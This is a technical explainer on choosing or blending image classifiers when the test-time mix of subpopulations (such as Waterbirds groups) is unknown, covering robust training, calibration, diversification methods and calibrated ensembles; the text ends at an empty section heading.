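# Selecting or combining classifiers when the test-time mix of subpopulations is unknown and unlabeled

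## The problem and why no single classifier is best for every mix

A classifier is a model that learns from labeled examples to assign each new input one of a fixed set of labels. The data it is used on rarely have the same make-up as the data it learned from. In a *subpopulation shift*, the kinds of input, called subpopulations or groups, stay the same and only their proportions change. This happens, for example, when a hospital adopts a model trained on scans from another hospital whose patients are younger. The *test mix* is the set of group proportions in the data the classifier is used on.

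Such shifts do the most damage when a classifier has learned a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change afterwards. A *core feature* keeps its relation to the label whatever the mix. Models that rely on spurious features tend to do very well on common groups and badly on rare ones. Training a model to ignore those features lowers its accuracy somewhat on the common groups and raises it on the rare ones. Someone with both kinds of model can either pick one candidate's answer for each input (selection) or merge the candidates' answers or weights (blending). Usually they have only unlabeled inputs and don't know the test mix.

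### Birds on the wrong background

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, an image benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time there.

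Label and background together define four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, where the background, the spurious feature, agrees with the label. The other two are the minority groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land, according to *Change is Hard*, a benchmark study of subpopulation shift by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

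Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses model parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples. Fifty-six images hardly change that average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. The size of the gap depends heavily on training details. When they stopped ERM after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%. A method that directly targets the worst group, stopped equally early, reached 86.0% on that group and 93.2% on average.

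Fifty-six images are too few to measure a group well, so the test set has each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' proportions in the training set. Their 97.3% therefore describes a test mix like the training mix, and the same model would score much lower if every test image counted equally.

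### The formal setting

Write $y$ for the label, $z$ for the spurious attribute (here the background) and $g=(y,z)$ for the group. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of inputs within group $g$. The training, or source, distribution and the test, or target, distribution are two mixtures of the same parts:

$$P_{\text{source}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{target}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g .$$

The weights in each mixture sum to one. Yang and colleagues use this form, and so do Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Mind the GAP*, who stress that $\beta$ is unknown at training time. The form assumes that $p(x\mid y,z)$ stays fixed. Waterbirds on land, for example, look the same in both mixtures, and only their proportion changes. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) attribute the change to a hidden common cause, such as a hospital's location, that affects $p(y,z)$ but not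 $p(x\mid y,z)$. They also note that the assumption excludes changes such as a new scanner or camera, which alter the inputs within every group and so can't be described by reweighting the groups.

At test time, a method receives a pool of inputs or a single input, without labels or $\beta$. Methods differ in the training data they need. The worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues needs the group of every training example, and Sun and colleagues also need labels for $z$ in training. Rudner and colleagues need only a small group-labeled set. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) replaces labels for the spurious feature with data from several training domains. Chen, Lee and colleagues assume the least in *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023), with no group labels anywhere and an unknown number of groups. Their method, COSMOS, picks among candidate classifiers by their confidence.

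Methods that train without group labels often still rely on a group-labeled validation set to choose among trained models, as Yang and colleagues noted after comparing 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They found that accuracy on the worst *class*, which needs only class labels, is a surprisingly good selection criterion when group labels are unavailable.

Unlike the others, Chen and colleagues assume that the label proportions $p(y)$ are the same in source and target. Their own evaluation does not meet this condition, because they test on each group separately and a single Waterbirds group contains only one kind of bird. The arithmetic below still holds, since it requires only that each $P_g$ is fixed.

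### Accuracy as a straight line

Let $a_g(f)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ on group $g$. Since the inputs within a group do not change, neither does this number, and the accuracy on any test mix is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\beta(f)=\sum_g \beta_g\,a_g(f).$$

A classifier's accuracy is linear in the mix of subpopulations, so its accuracies on the four Waterbirds groups determine its accuracy on every possible Waterbirds test set, up to sampling noise. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies for an ERM model and for a robust one trained with JTT (Just Train Twice). The ERM model is more accurate on landbirds on land (96.74% vs. 92.99%) and waterbirds on water (99.24% vs. 95.36%), while the JTT model is more accurate on landbirds on water (86.77% vs. 76.09%) and waterbirds on land (87.55% vs. 76.82%).

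Weighting the two majority groups equally, and likewise the two minority groups, reduces the mix to a single number, the majority share $m$. ERM then has about 98.0% on the majority side and 76.5% on the minority side, against 94.2% and 87.2% for the robust classifier. In percentage points,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ERM}}(m)\approx 76.5+21.5\,m,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}(m)\approx 87.2+7.0\,m .$$

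The lines cross at $m\approx 0.74$. The robust classifier is more accurate below that majority share, and ERM is more accurate above it. The equal weighting hardly matters, because the crossing is at 74.0% for landbirds alone and 73.4% for waterbirds alone. The slope of each line shows how much that model's accuracy depends on the background agreeing with the bird. The robust classifier's line still rises by seven points, so it still relies on the background, though less than ERM does.

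At an even mix of groups, ERM scores 87.2% and the robust classifier 90.7%. Using each where it is better, ERM on the majority groups and the robust classifier on the minority groups, would give 92.6%. A good enough rule could score even higher, since the two models may fail on different birds within a group.

A user who knows the test mix can deploy the better single classifier for it. This helps most at the extremes, where it gains up to 3.8 points over always using the robust model and up to 10.7 over always using ERM. It does not help at the crossing, where both models score about 92.3%. Knowing the group of each input helps most at the crossing, where choosing a classifier by group would reach about 95.1%.

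The reason for the trade-off goes deeper than flaws in either model. By Bayes' rule the best possible prediction depends on the mix:

$$p_{\text{target}}(y,z\mid x)\ \propto\ p(x\mid y,z)\;p_{\text{target}}(y,z).$$

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and an image shows a blurred bird on water whose shape favors "landbird" by three to one. At the training mix, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so the background favors "waterbird" by nineteen to one. Combined, the odds are 19 to 3 for "waterbird", a probability of 86%. At an even mix, the background carries no information, so the best answer is "landbird", with a probability of 75%. A fixed rule gives this image the same answer at both mixes, so it cannot give the best answer at both.

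Sun and colleagues compare this with reading a medical test, where a positive result means less if the disease is rare among patients of that background. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* concludes more generally that a predictor restricted to stable features is unlikely to be the best one in any given domain. In its colored-digit example, shape gives the right label only 75% of the time, so a model that ignores color cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however well color predicts the label in the data at hand.

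Much larger models show the same tension. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from GPT-4o's errors on visual questions, such as the one between being near a lake and being wet. They then generated new images with the same misleading features. Fifteen vision-language models scored between 30 and 50 points lower on these than on ordinary questions. The benchmark favors hard cases, because it includes a type only if the misleading feature lowered the score of at least one of three leading models by at least 30 points. Fine-tuning one model on such images raised its accuracy on unseen types from 35.2% to 78.4% but reduced its overall performance by 14%.

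### Three goals that disagree

If no classifier wins on every mix, "best" needs a definition. Three are in use.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is also the lowest accuracy the classifier can have on any mix of the groups. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, this is because accuracy is linear in the group proportions, and a linear function over mixtures reaches its minimum at a mix made of one group.

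*Average accuracy over mixes* is a classifier's mean accuracy across a range of test mixes. Chen and colleagues use majority shares of 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent, together with the single groups. Because accuracy is linear in the majority share and these shares are symmetric around one half, the average must equal the accuracy at an even mix. Their results match this, at 87.22% for ERM and 90.71% for the robust model. The ranking therefore depends on the range chosen, and a range centered on 90% majority would put ERM first.

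*Regret* is how far a method's accuracy on a group or mix falls below that of the best single candidate on the same group or mix. Chen and colleagues average it over the groups, but the largest value can also be used. Regret counts only lost accuracy that some candidate could have achieved, so a group that is hard for every candidate does not dominate it the way such a group dominates worst-group accuracy.

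The table shows all three applied to the four group accuracies above. It includes a deliberately crude blend that sends a random quarter of inputs to ERM and the rest to the robust classifier.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy, even mix | Accuracy, 90% majority | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.1 | 87.2 | 95.8 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Robust classifier | 86.8 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
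| Random, one in four to ERM | 84.1 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Better candidate for each group | 86.8 | 92.6 | 96.9 | 0 | 0 |

Leave the last row aside, since it requires knowing the groups. The robust classifier wins on worst-group accuracy, ERM wins if the mixes that matter are mostly majority, and the random blend, which is nobody's idea of a good method, has the smallest largest regret. The last row makes a different point. On worst-group accuracy it ties with the robust classifier, so anyone who reports only that number will see no benefit from choosing well on the majority groups. (Chen and colleagues report average regrets of 5.94 for ERM and 2.50 for the robust model. These are higher because they compare against the best of three candidates.)

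### Confidence and calibration

Without labels, the most readily available signal is the classifier's own *confidence*, the probability it gives to the label it predicts. Confidence helps only if it means something. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

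$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p .$$

The usual measure of departure from this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_i$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr| .$$

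Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident, with errors typically between 4 and 10 percent. The standard remedy is *temperature scaling*. A network produces a raw score $s_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T>0$ first:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} .$$

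A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy loss on labeled data held out from training. On photographs of 200 bird species, fitting this single number cut a network's ECE from 9.19% to 1.85%.

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number $T$, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the predicted label or the accuracy. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores with this property. They also show that $T$ is easy to fit and has a single best value, provided the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, the fit pushes $T$ toward zero and confidence toward certainty. The ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly,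 so those images cannot be used to fit $T$.

Temperature therefore cannot change a single classifier's decision, but it can change a decision made by comparing the confidences of two classifiers. With two labels, if the first candidate's scores differ by 2 and the second's by 1.5, their confidences are 0.88 and 0.82. If calibration assigns the first candidate $T=2$, its confidence drops to 0.73, and the second candidate, still at 0.82, becomes the more confident one. Any method that compares confidences across candidates therefore depends on the temperatures chosen.

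Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the mix. At a 95% majority share, the ERM model above is about 96.9% accurate. If it gave every image a confidence of 0.969, its ECE at that mix would be zero, but on minority groups its confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 20 points. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution, which is not the case here.

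### Why unlabeled data are not enough

When two candidate classifiers choose between two labels, they are right or wrong together wherever they agree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree. If these make up a fraction $d$ of all inputs, and the first classifier is right on a fraction $q$ of them, its accuracy minus the second's is $d(2q-1)$. We can estimate $d$ from unlabeled inputs alone, but estimating $q$ requires other information.

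Suppose two worlds have identical training data and identical unlabeled test inputs, but the first candidate is right on every disputed input in one world and the second candidate is right on every disputed input in the other. Any selection rule has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same answers in both. Each answer it gives on a disputed input is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those inputs averages 50% across the two worlds. Adding randomness to the rule does not change this average.

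Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) published this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their first proposition assumes that the user knows the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly. Without further assumptions, the user can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if that knowledge leaves just one possible $p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)$. To prove the "only if" direction, they suppose that two such conditionals remain possible and construct a classifier that always predicts a label less likely under the first than under the second. Its error is strictly higher if the first conditional is the true one, and the user cannot determine from the data which one is true. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

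Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose weights change between source and target. The change might be a *label shift*, in which the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same but the classes become more or less common, or a *covariate shift*, in which the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Both explanations fit the same data but imply different errors for the same classifier. Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong and seems to result from a sign error in the derivation. If the classes are equally common in the source, a cut-off halfway between the curves has the same error under both explanations. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

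The proposition concerns estimating accuracy, but choosing a classifier requires only ranking the candidates. The two-worlds argument shows that even this ranking cannot be determined unless something restricts how labels can depend on inputs.

Fixed $P_g$ is a strong limit of that kind. If a user knows what each group's inputs look like, and no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others, then only one set of weights $\beta$ fits the pool of test inputs, and $\beta$ determines everything else. But knowing what each group's inputs look like normally requires group labels in training, and without them a method needs some other assumption. Chen and colleagues assume that the more confident candidate is the more suitable one. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* requires the core and spurious features to be independent given the label and the domain. The unlabeled pool cannot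 fully confirm such an assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of the problem.

### When the spurious feature is a protected attribute

So far we have considered only accuracy, which is reasonable for bird backgrounds. In CelebA, another common benchmark, the label is whether a celebrity is blond and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men make up about 1% of the training data. When a photograph is ambiguous, a classifier that adapts to the mix would use the person's apparent gender to decide, because that improves accuracy.

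This step matters little when predicting hair color, but for a loan or job application it could amount to treating two otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Chen and colleagues say their method should not be used where shortcuts correspond to attributes such as race, gender or age, although CelebA is one of their four test sets. Sun and colleagues concede that under some notions of equal treatment, relying on such features is "problematic or even forbidden". They reply that people often adopt equal-treatment rules so that models work well in populations with a different make-up, and that adapting to the mix serves this aim directly.

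The reply is persuasive when the rule is meant to perform well for everyone. A doctor who considers how common a disease is among similar patients does not usually wrong the patient. But the reply does not answer someone who holds that a decision about a person must not depend on the person's group at all, even if using the group improves accuracy. In such cases the robust classifier is the right choice even on mixes where it scores lower. It should still be checked, because the robust classifier in the Waterbirds example lost seven points when the background did not match the bird.

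## Training candidates that rely on different features

Selection and blending can help only where the candidates differ. If two candidates are each 90% accurate, a perfect selection rule, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, would score $1-P(\text{both wrong})$. That is 90% if the two fail on the same inputs, 99% if their errors are independent and 100% if their errors never coincide. With two labels, averaging the candidates' probabilities cannot beat the perfect selection rule, because if both give the true label a probability below one half, so does every weighted average of them. With three or more labels, an average can occasionally be right where both candidates are wrong, since both may rank the true label second.

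Training the same network twice from different random starting points does little to make the two copies rely on different features, because both tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label (simplicity bias). In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained two networks independently on a harder version of Waterbirds, with both minority groups removed from the training set so that bird and background agreed in every training image. Averaging the two networks gave 34.8% accuracy on the worst group, and using labeled target images to pick the better one gave only 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background.

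### Training for the average and for the minority groups

The most direct way to get a varied pool is to train one candidate for average accuracy and another for the minority groups. ERM supplies the first, usually a *shortcut classifier*, one that relies heavily on a spurious feature. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, supplies the second. It needs a group label for every training example and minimizes the mean loss of whichever group is doing worst:

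$$J_{\text{group DRO}}=\max_g \frac1{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell_i .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Nguyen (2022) notes that group DRO can overfit small groups and so needs strong regularization, meaning constraints that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely (*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*). A large network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land, and after that its training loss on them no longer indicates how well it will classify new ones.

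Group labels for a whole training set are expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes in their place. Their method, JTT, trains an ERM model for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$. It then trains a second model in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

$$J_{\text{JTT}}=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i .$$

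The first model has to stop early, because a fully trained one may make no mistakes and leave $E$ empty. Liu and colleagues compared the three methods, in percent:

| | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| JTT | no | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | yes | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

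On Waterbirds, ERM's average accuracy on the training mix is about four points higher than that of the other two methods, but its worst-group accuracy is 14 to 19 points lower. ERM and either of the other two therefore make a useful pair of candidates.

JTT's error set contains both minority and majority groups. On Waterbirds it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. Judging by the group sizes and the rates that Liu and colleagues report, about half the set was waterbirds on water, a majority group. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the early model misclassifies many of them on either background. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so the balance of groups in the set matters far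 more than the particular images.

JTT still needs group labels to set its hyperparameters. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM figures in the table. But a small labeled set is enough. With 119 validation images, JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, and with half as many it reached 76.0%.

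*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) describes LISA, which changes the training examples instead of their weights by blending pairs that share a label but come from different domains. A waterbird on water blended with a waterbird on land is still labeled "waterbird", but its background is part water and part land, so the background predicts the label less well. LISA needs a training set labeled with the domain or spurious attribute, and it produces a single classifier that relies less on that attribute. Blending only within groups does not remove the spurious information. Blending arbitrary pairs worked better than LISA on data without spurious correlations and worse on data with them.

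### Finding minority examples without group labels

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to avoid using group labels even for tuning. Kumar trains an ERM model to convergence, blurs every training image heavily and flags the images whose predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of each minority group, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains with all four sets equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

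Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group, but giving extra weight to some majority images does little harm. Landbirds on land, the largest group, lost 1.9 points. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule and memorizes the others one by one, which makes its predictions on the memorized images fragile. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, in which heavy blur removes the details of a bird but leaves water or forest recognizable. The model then relies on the background, so its answer changes where background and bird conflict. If so, the test would miss minority examples whenever the spurious feature is a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray.

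*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new training images instead of reusing old ones. It clusters the images of each class by their features in CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures typical of each cluster. It adds generated images, mostly from the rare clusters, to the training set and trains a classifier with ERM, then retrains the last layer on synthetic images spread evenly over the clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Both figures are higher than JTT's, although JTT used group labels for tuning and SAGE uses none.

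### Asking for disagreement

If the spurious feature matches the label in every training example, there are no minority examples to reweight, blend or imitate. Unlabeled target inputs can supply the missing combinations of feature and label. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background make the same predictions on these photographs, but different predictions for a cow in the desert. One can therefore train several models to fit the source labels while differing from one another in their predictions on the target inputs.

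DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several *heads*, which are final classification layers on one shared network. With $\hat y_i$ for the prediction of head $f_i$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{source}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\bigr)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr),$$

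where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The first term is ordinary loss on the labeled source data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target inputs, which is zero when knowing one prediction tells us nothing about the other. The third keeps a head from giving the whole target set a single label, by holding its label proportions near a chosen $p(y)$, often that of the source. Lee and colleagues ask for independence rather than opposition because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree everywhere while using the same feature.

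By default, DivDis trains two heads, requests labels for the 16 target images on which they differ most, and keeps the more accurate head. On the version of Waterbirds without minority examples, this gave 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with about 35% for independently trained networks. The 82.4% is the accuracy of the better head, which someone without target labels could not identify this way. Lee and colleagues suggest one alternative that needs only source images, in which a person looks at heat maps of the regions each head uses. This works if the person already knows which feature is the core one.

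D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at the same time, trains separate models one after another. The first, $h_1$, is an ERM model. The second minimizes its own source loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty, averaged over the unlabeled inputs:

$$\mathcal A(h_1,h_2)=-\log\bigl(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\bigr).$$

Here $p_i^{(y)}$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to label $y$. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in a small case where two binary features, such as color and shape, both match the label perfectly in training. If the first model uses only color, and the unlabeled data contain, in equal proportions, every combination of features and label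 that is missing from training, then the second model uses only shape.

In the D-BAT experiments, the ERM model classified 12.3% of colored digits correctly, close to chance, while the better D-BAT model reached 90.2%. On tumor images from a new hospital, ERM reached 80.3% and D-BAT 93.1%. The unlabeled data need not come from the test set, since D-BAT still reached 88.8% with unlabeled images from a different hospital. The method fails if the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, because the second model can then disagree on them without learning a new feature.

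### What the disagreement losses assume about the target

Both losses rely on an implicit assumption about the test mix. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) makes it explicit with the *mix rate* $r$, the fraction of target inputs on which two concepts, such as bird and background, imply different labels. On Waterbirds, $r$ is the minority share, or $1-m$ in the earlier notation.

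A loss should at least give its lowest value to the correct pair of classifiers, one for each concept. D-BAT's penalty is zero for that pair only if the concepts disagree on every target input, so it requires $r=1$. DivDis's mutual information is zero for the pair only if the concepts are independent in the target. If concept $i$ gives label $y$ to a fraction $q_i^{(y)}$ of the target inputs, that means

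$$r=q_1^{(0)}q_2^{(1)}+q_1^{(1)}q_2^{(0)},$$

which is one half whenever either concept splits the inputs evenly. The unlabeled Waterbirds images in these experiments are balanced in the same way as the test set, so they meet DivDis's assumption exactly. A real target set whose mix resembles the training mix, with $r$ around 0.05, would be far from both.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the two methods on images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Each method did best at the mix rate assumed in its loss, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. Adding candidates did not help. On Waterbirds without minority examples, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% on the worst group with either two or five models. The choice of network and pretraining mattered more, with gaps of 10 to 20 points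 between the best option and the second best. These results already use the best candidate from each pool, so a better selection rule could not recover the losses, which occurred because the pools lacked a good classifier.

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, replaces the exact mix rate with a lower bound. With two heads there are two ways to disagree, (0,1) and (1,0), and the user assumes that each occurs in at least some fraction of the $N$ target inputs. For the pattern (0,1), with assumed fraction $\bar r_{01}$, ACE takes the $k=\bar r_{01}N$ inputs on which the heads already come closest to it, a set $T_{01}$, and adds the loss

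$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\bigl[-\log p_1^{(0)}(x)-\log p_2^{(1)}(x)\bigr].$$

It does the same for (1,0). This pushes the heads to disagree more confidently where they already disagree most and leaves them free to agree on everything else. The correct pair has zero loss as long as the assumed fractions do not exceed the true ones, but other pairs can also reach zero loss. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can also learn to disagree over irrelevant features.

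Across six datasets in which the two concepts always agreed in training, ACE with a total bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. On ordinary Waterbirds, the 0.5 version reached 70.9% on the worst group, against 67.7% for DivDis and 33.1% for D-BAT. Its other head was also a better background classifier than DivDis's (90.7% against 72.9%), which is useful if the pool also needs a shortcut classifier. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts, so these figures again measure the quality of the candidates in the pool, not how well a method can choose among them without labels.

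To choose the bound, Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they knew the true mix rates when they set the cut-off for "noticeably". A bound of 0.1 would already be too high for a target set with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set.

### Many small classifiers on shared features

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, seek variety in the last layer alone. They train a network with ERM, freeze everything below the last layer and replace that layer with 15 small classifiers. Each has one *prototype* per class, a learned point in the network's feature space, and gives a class more probability the closer the input's features $f(x)$ lie to its prototype:

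$$P_j(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(y)})}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(k)})}} ,$$

where $p_j^{(y)}$ is the prototype of classifier $j$ for class $y$, and $D$ is a scaled distance between vectors normalized to length one.

To make the classifiers differ, the method trains each one on a different random subset of held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every class. It also penalizes the inner products between prototypes of the same class, which pushes each new prototype away from the earlier, fixed ones. It then averages the 15 sets of probabilities with equal weights and picks the most probable label.

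The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) when training uses no group labels. The baselines in the last column rebalance the data or retrain the last layer in other ways, and some use a weaker ERM network.

| Dataset | ERM | Prototype ensemble | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| CelebA | 66.5 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| CivilComments | 69.4 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.5 | 70.9 | 73.4 |
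| MetaShift | 80.0 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| CheXpert | 75.6 | 76.8 | 75.8 |
| ImageNetBG | 86.4 | 88.1 | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Living17 | 53.3 | 63.0 | not reported |

The ensemble beats ERM on eight of the nine datasets and loses to another baseline on two. To and colleagues tuned it for worst-group accuracy on validation data, which normally requires group labels. However, on two of the three datasets they checked, other settings changed the results by only one or two points. When group labels were also available for retraining, accuracy rose to 90.3% on CelebA and 91.7% on MetaShift.

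Variety among the prototypes seems to account for only part of the gain. Increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7%, averaged over four datasets, and adding more did not help. On Waterbirds, the total relative improvement over ERM is 21%, so much of it probably comes from retraining the last layer on balanced data, which also happens with a single prototype per class.

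The ensemble is also limited as a source of candidates because all 15 classifiers read the same frozen features. If ERM discarded a core feature while training the network, none of them can use it. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method with a shared encoder, and it is why D-BAT trains each model in full, which takes much more compute.

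## Averaging predictions or weights

The simplest way to blend classifiers is to fix the rule before any test data arrive. This requires trained candidates and some labeled source data held out from training, but no group labels or estimate of the test mix. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) blended an ERM model with a robust one this way. The blend beat both models on many shifts, but not where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, as in the minority groups of Waterbirds.

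### Calibrated ensembles

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models on the same input. The method of Kumar and colleagues has three steps:

1. On held-out source data, find the temperature $T_{\text{ERM}}$ at which the ERM model's mean confidence equals its accuracy.
2. Find $T_{\text{rob}}$ for the robust model in the same way.
3. For each test input, add the two models' probabilities for each label and predict the label with the largest total:

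$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y\;\Bigl[\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(a(x)/T_{\text{ERM}}\bigr)_y+\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(b(x)/T_{\text{rob}}\bigr)_y\Bigr].$$

Here $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the raw scores of the ERM model and the robust model. Mean confidence falls steadily as $T$ rises, so a binary search can find each temperature. In the experiments, 500 labeled examples were enough. Each prediction takes twice as much computation as with one model.

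The case for adding comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the two models' outputs are independent given the label, so that once we know the bird is a waterbird, the ERM model's scores tell us nothing more about the robust model's. Then

$$P(y\mid a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid a)\,P(y\mid b)}{P(y)} .$$

If all labels are equally common, the denominator is constant. If both models are calibrated, $P(y\mid a)$ is the softmax of $a$, and likewise for $b$. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum $a_y+b_y$, so the label with the largest sum is the most probable one given both outputs, and no other rule that uses only these two outputs has a lower error on the source distribution. When labels are not equally common, the correct sum is $a_y+b_y-\log P(y)$.

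The proof requires every probability a model gives to be correct, while temperature scaling only matches an average. It also assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful for two models given the same photograph, since a blurred bird is hard for both. Finally, the proof adds scores, whereas the method adds probabilities, which Kumar and colleagues found slightly more reliable on shifted data. With two labels this difference disappears, because both sums pick the label favored by the more confident model.

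Calibration matters because one overconfident member can determine the ensemble's predictions. Suppose the ERM model favors "waterbird" by a score difference of 0.5 and the robust model favors "landbird" by 1.5. The sum favors "landbird" by 1.0. Multiplying all the ERM model's scores by ten leaves its own predictions unchanged, but the sum then favors "waterbird" by 3.5. As the multiplier grows, the ensemble's predictions become those of the ERM model. Such scaling can happen when training keeps enlarging a large network's weights to reduce the training loss.

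### When the spurious feature is missing, weakened or reversed

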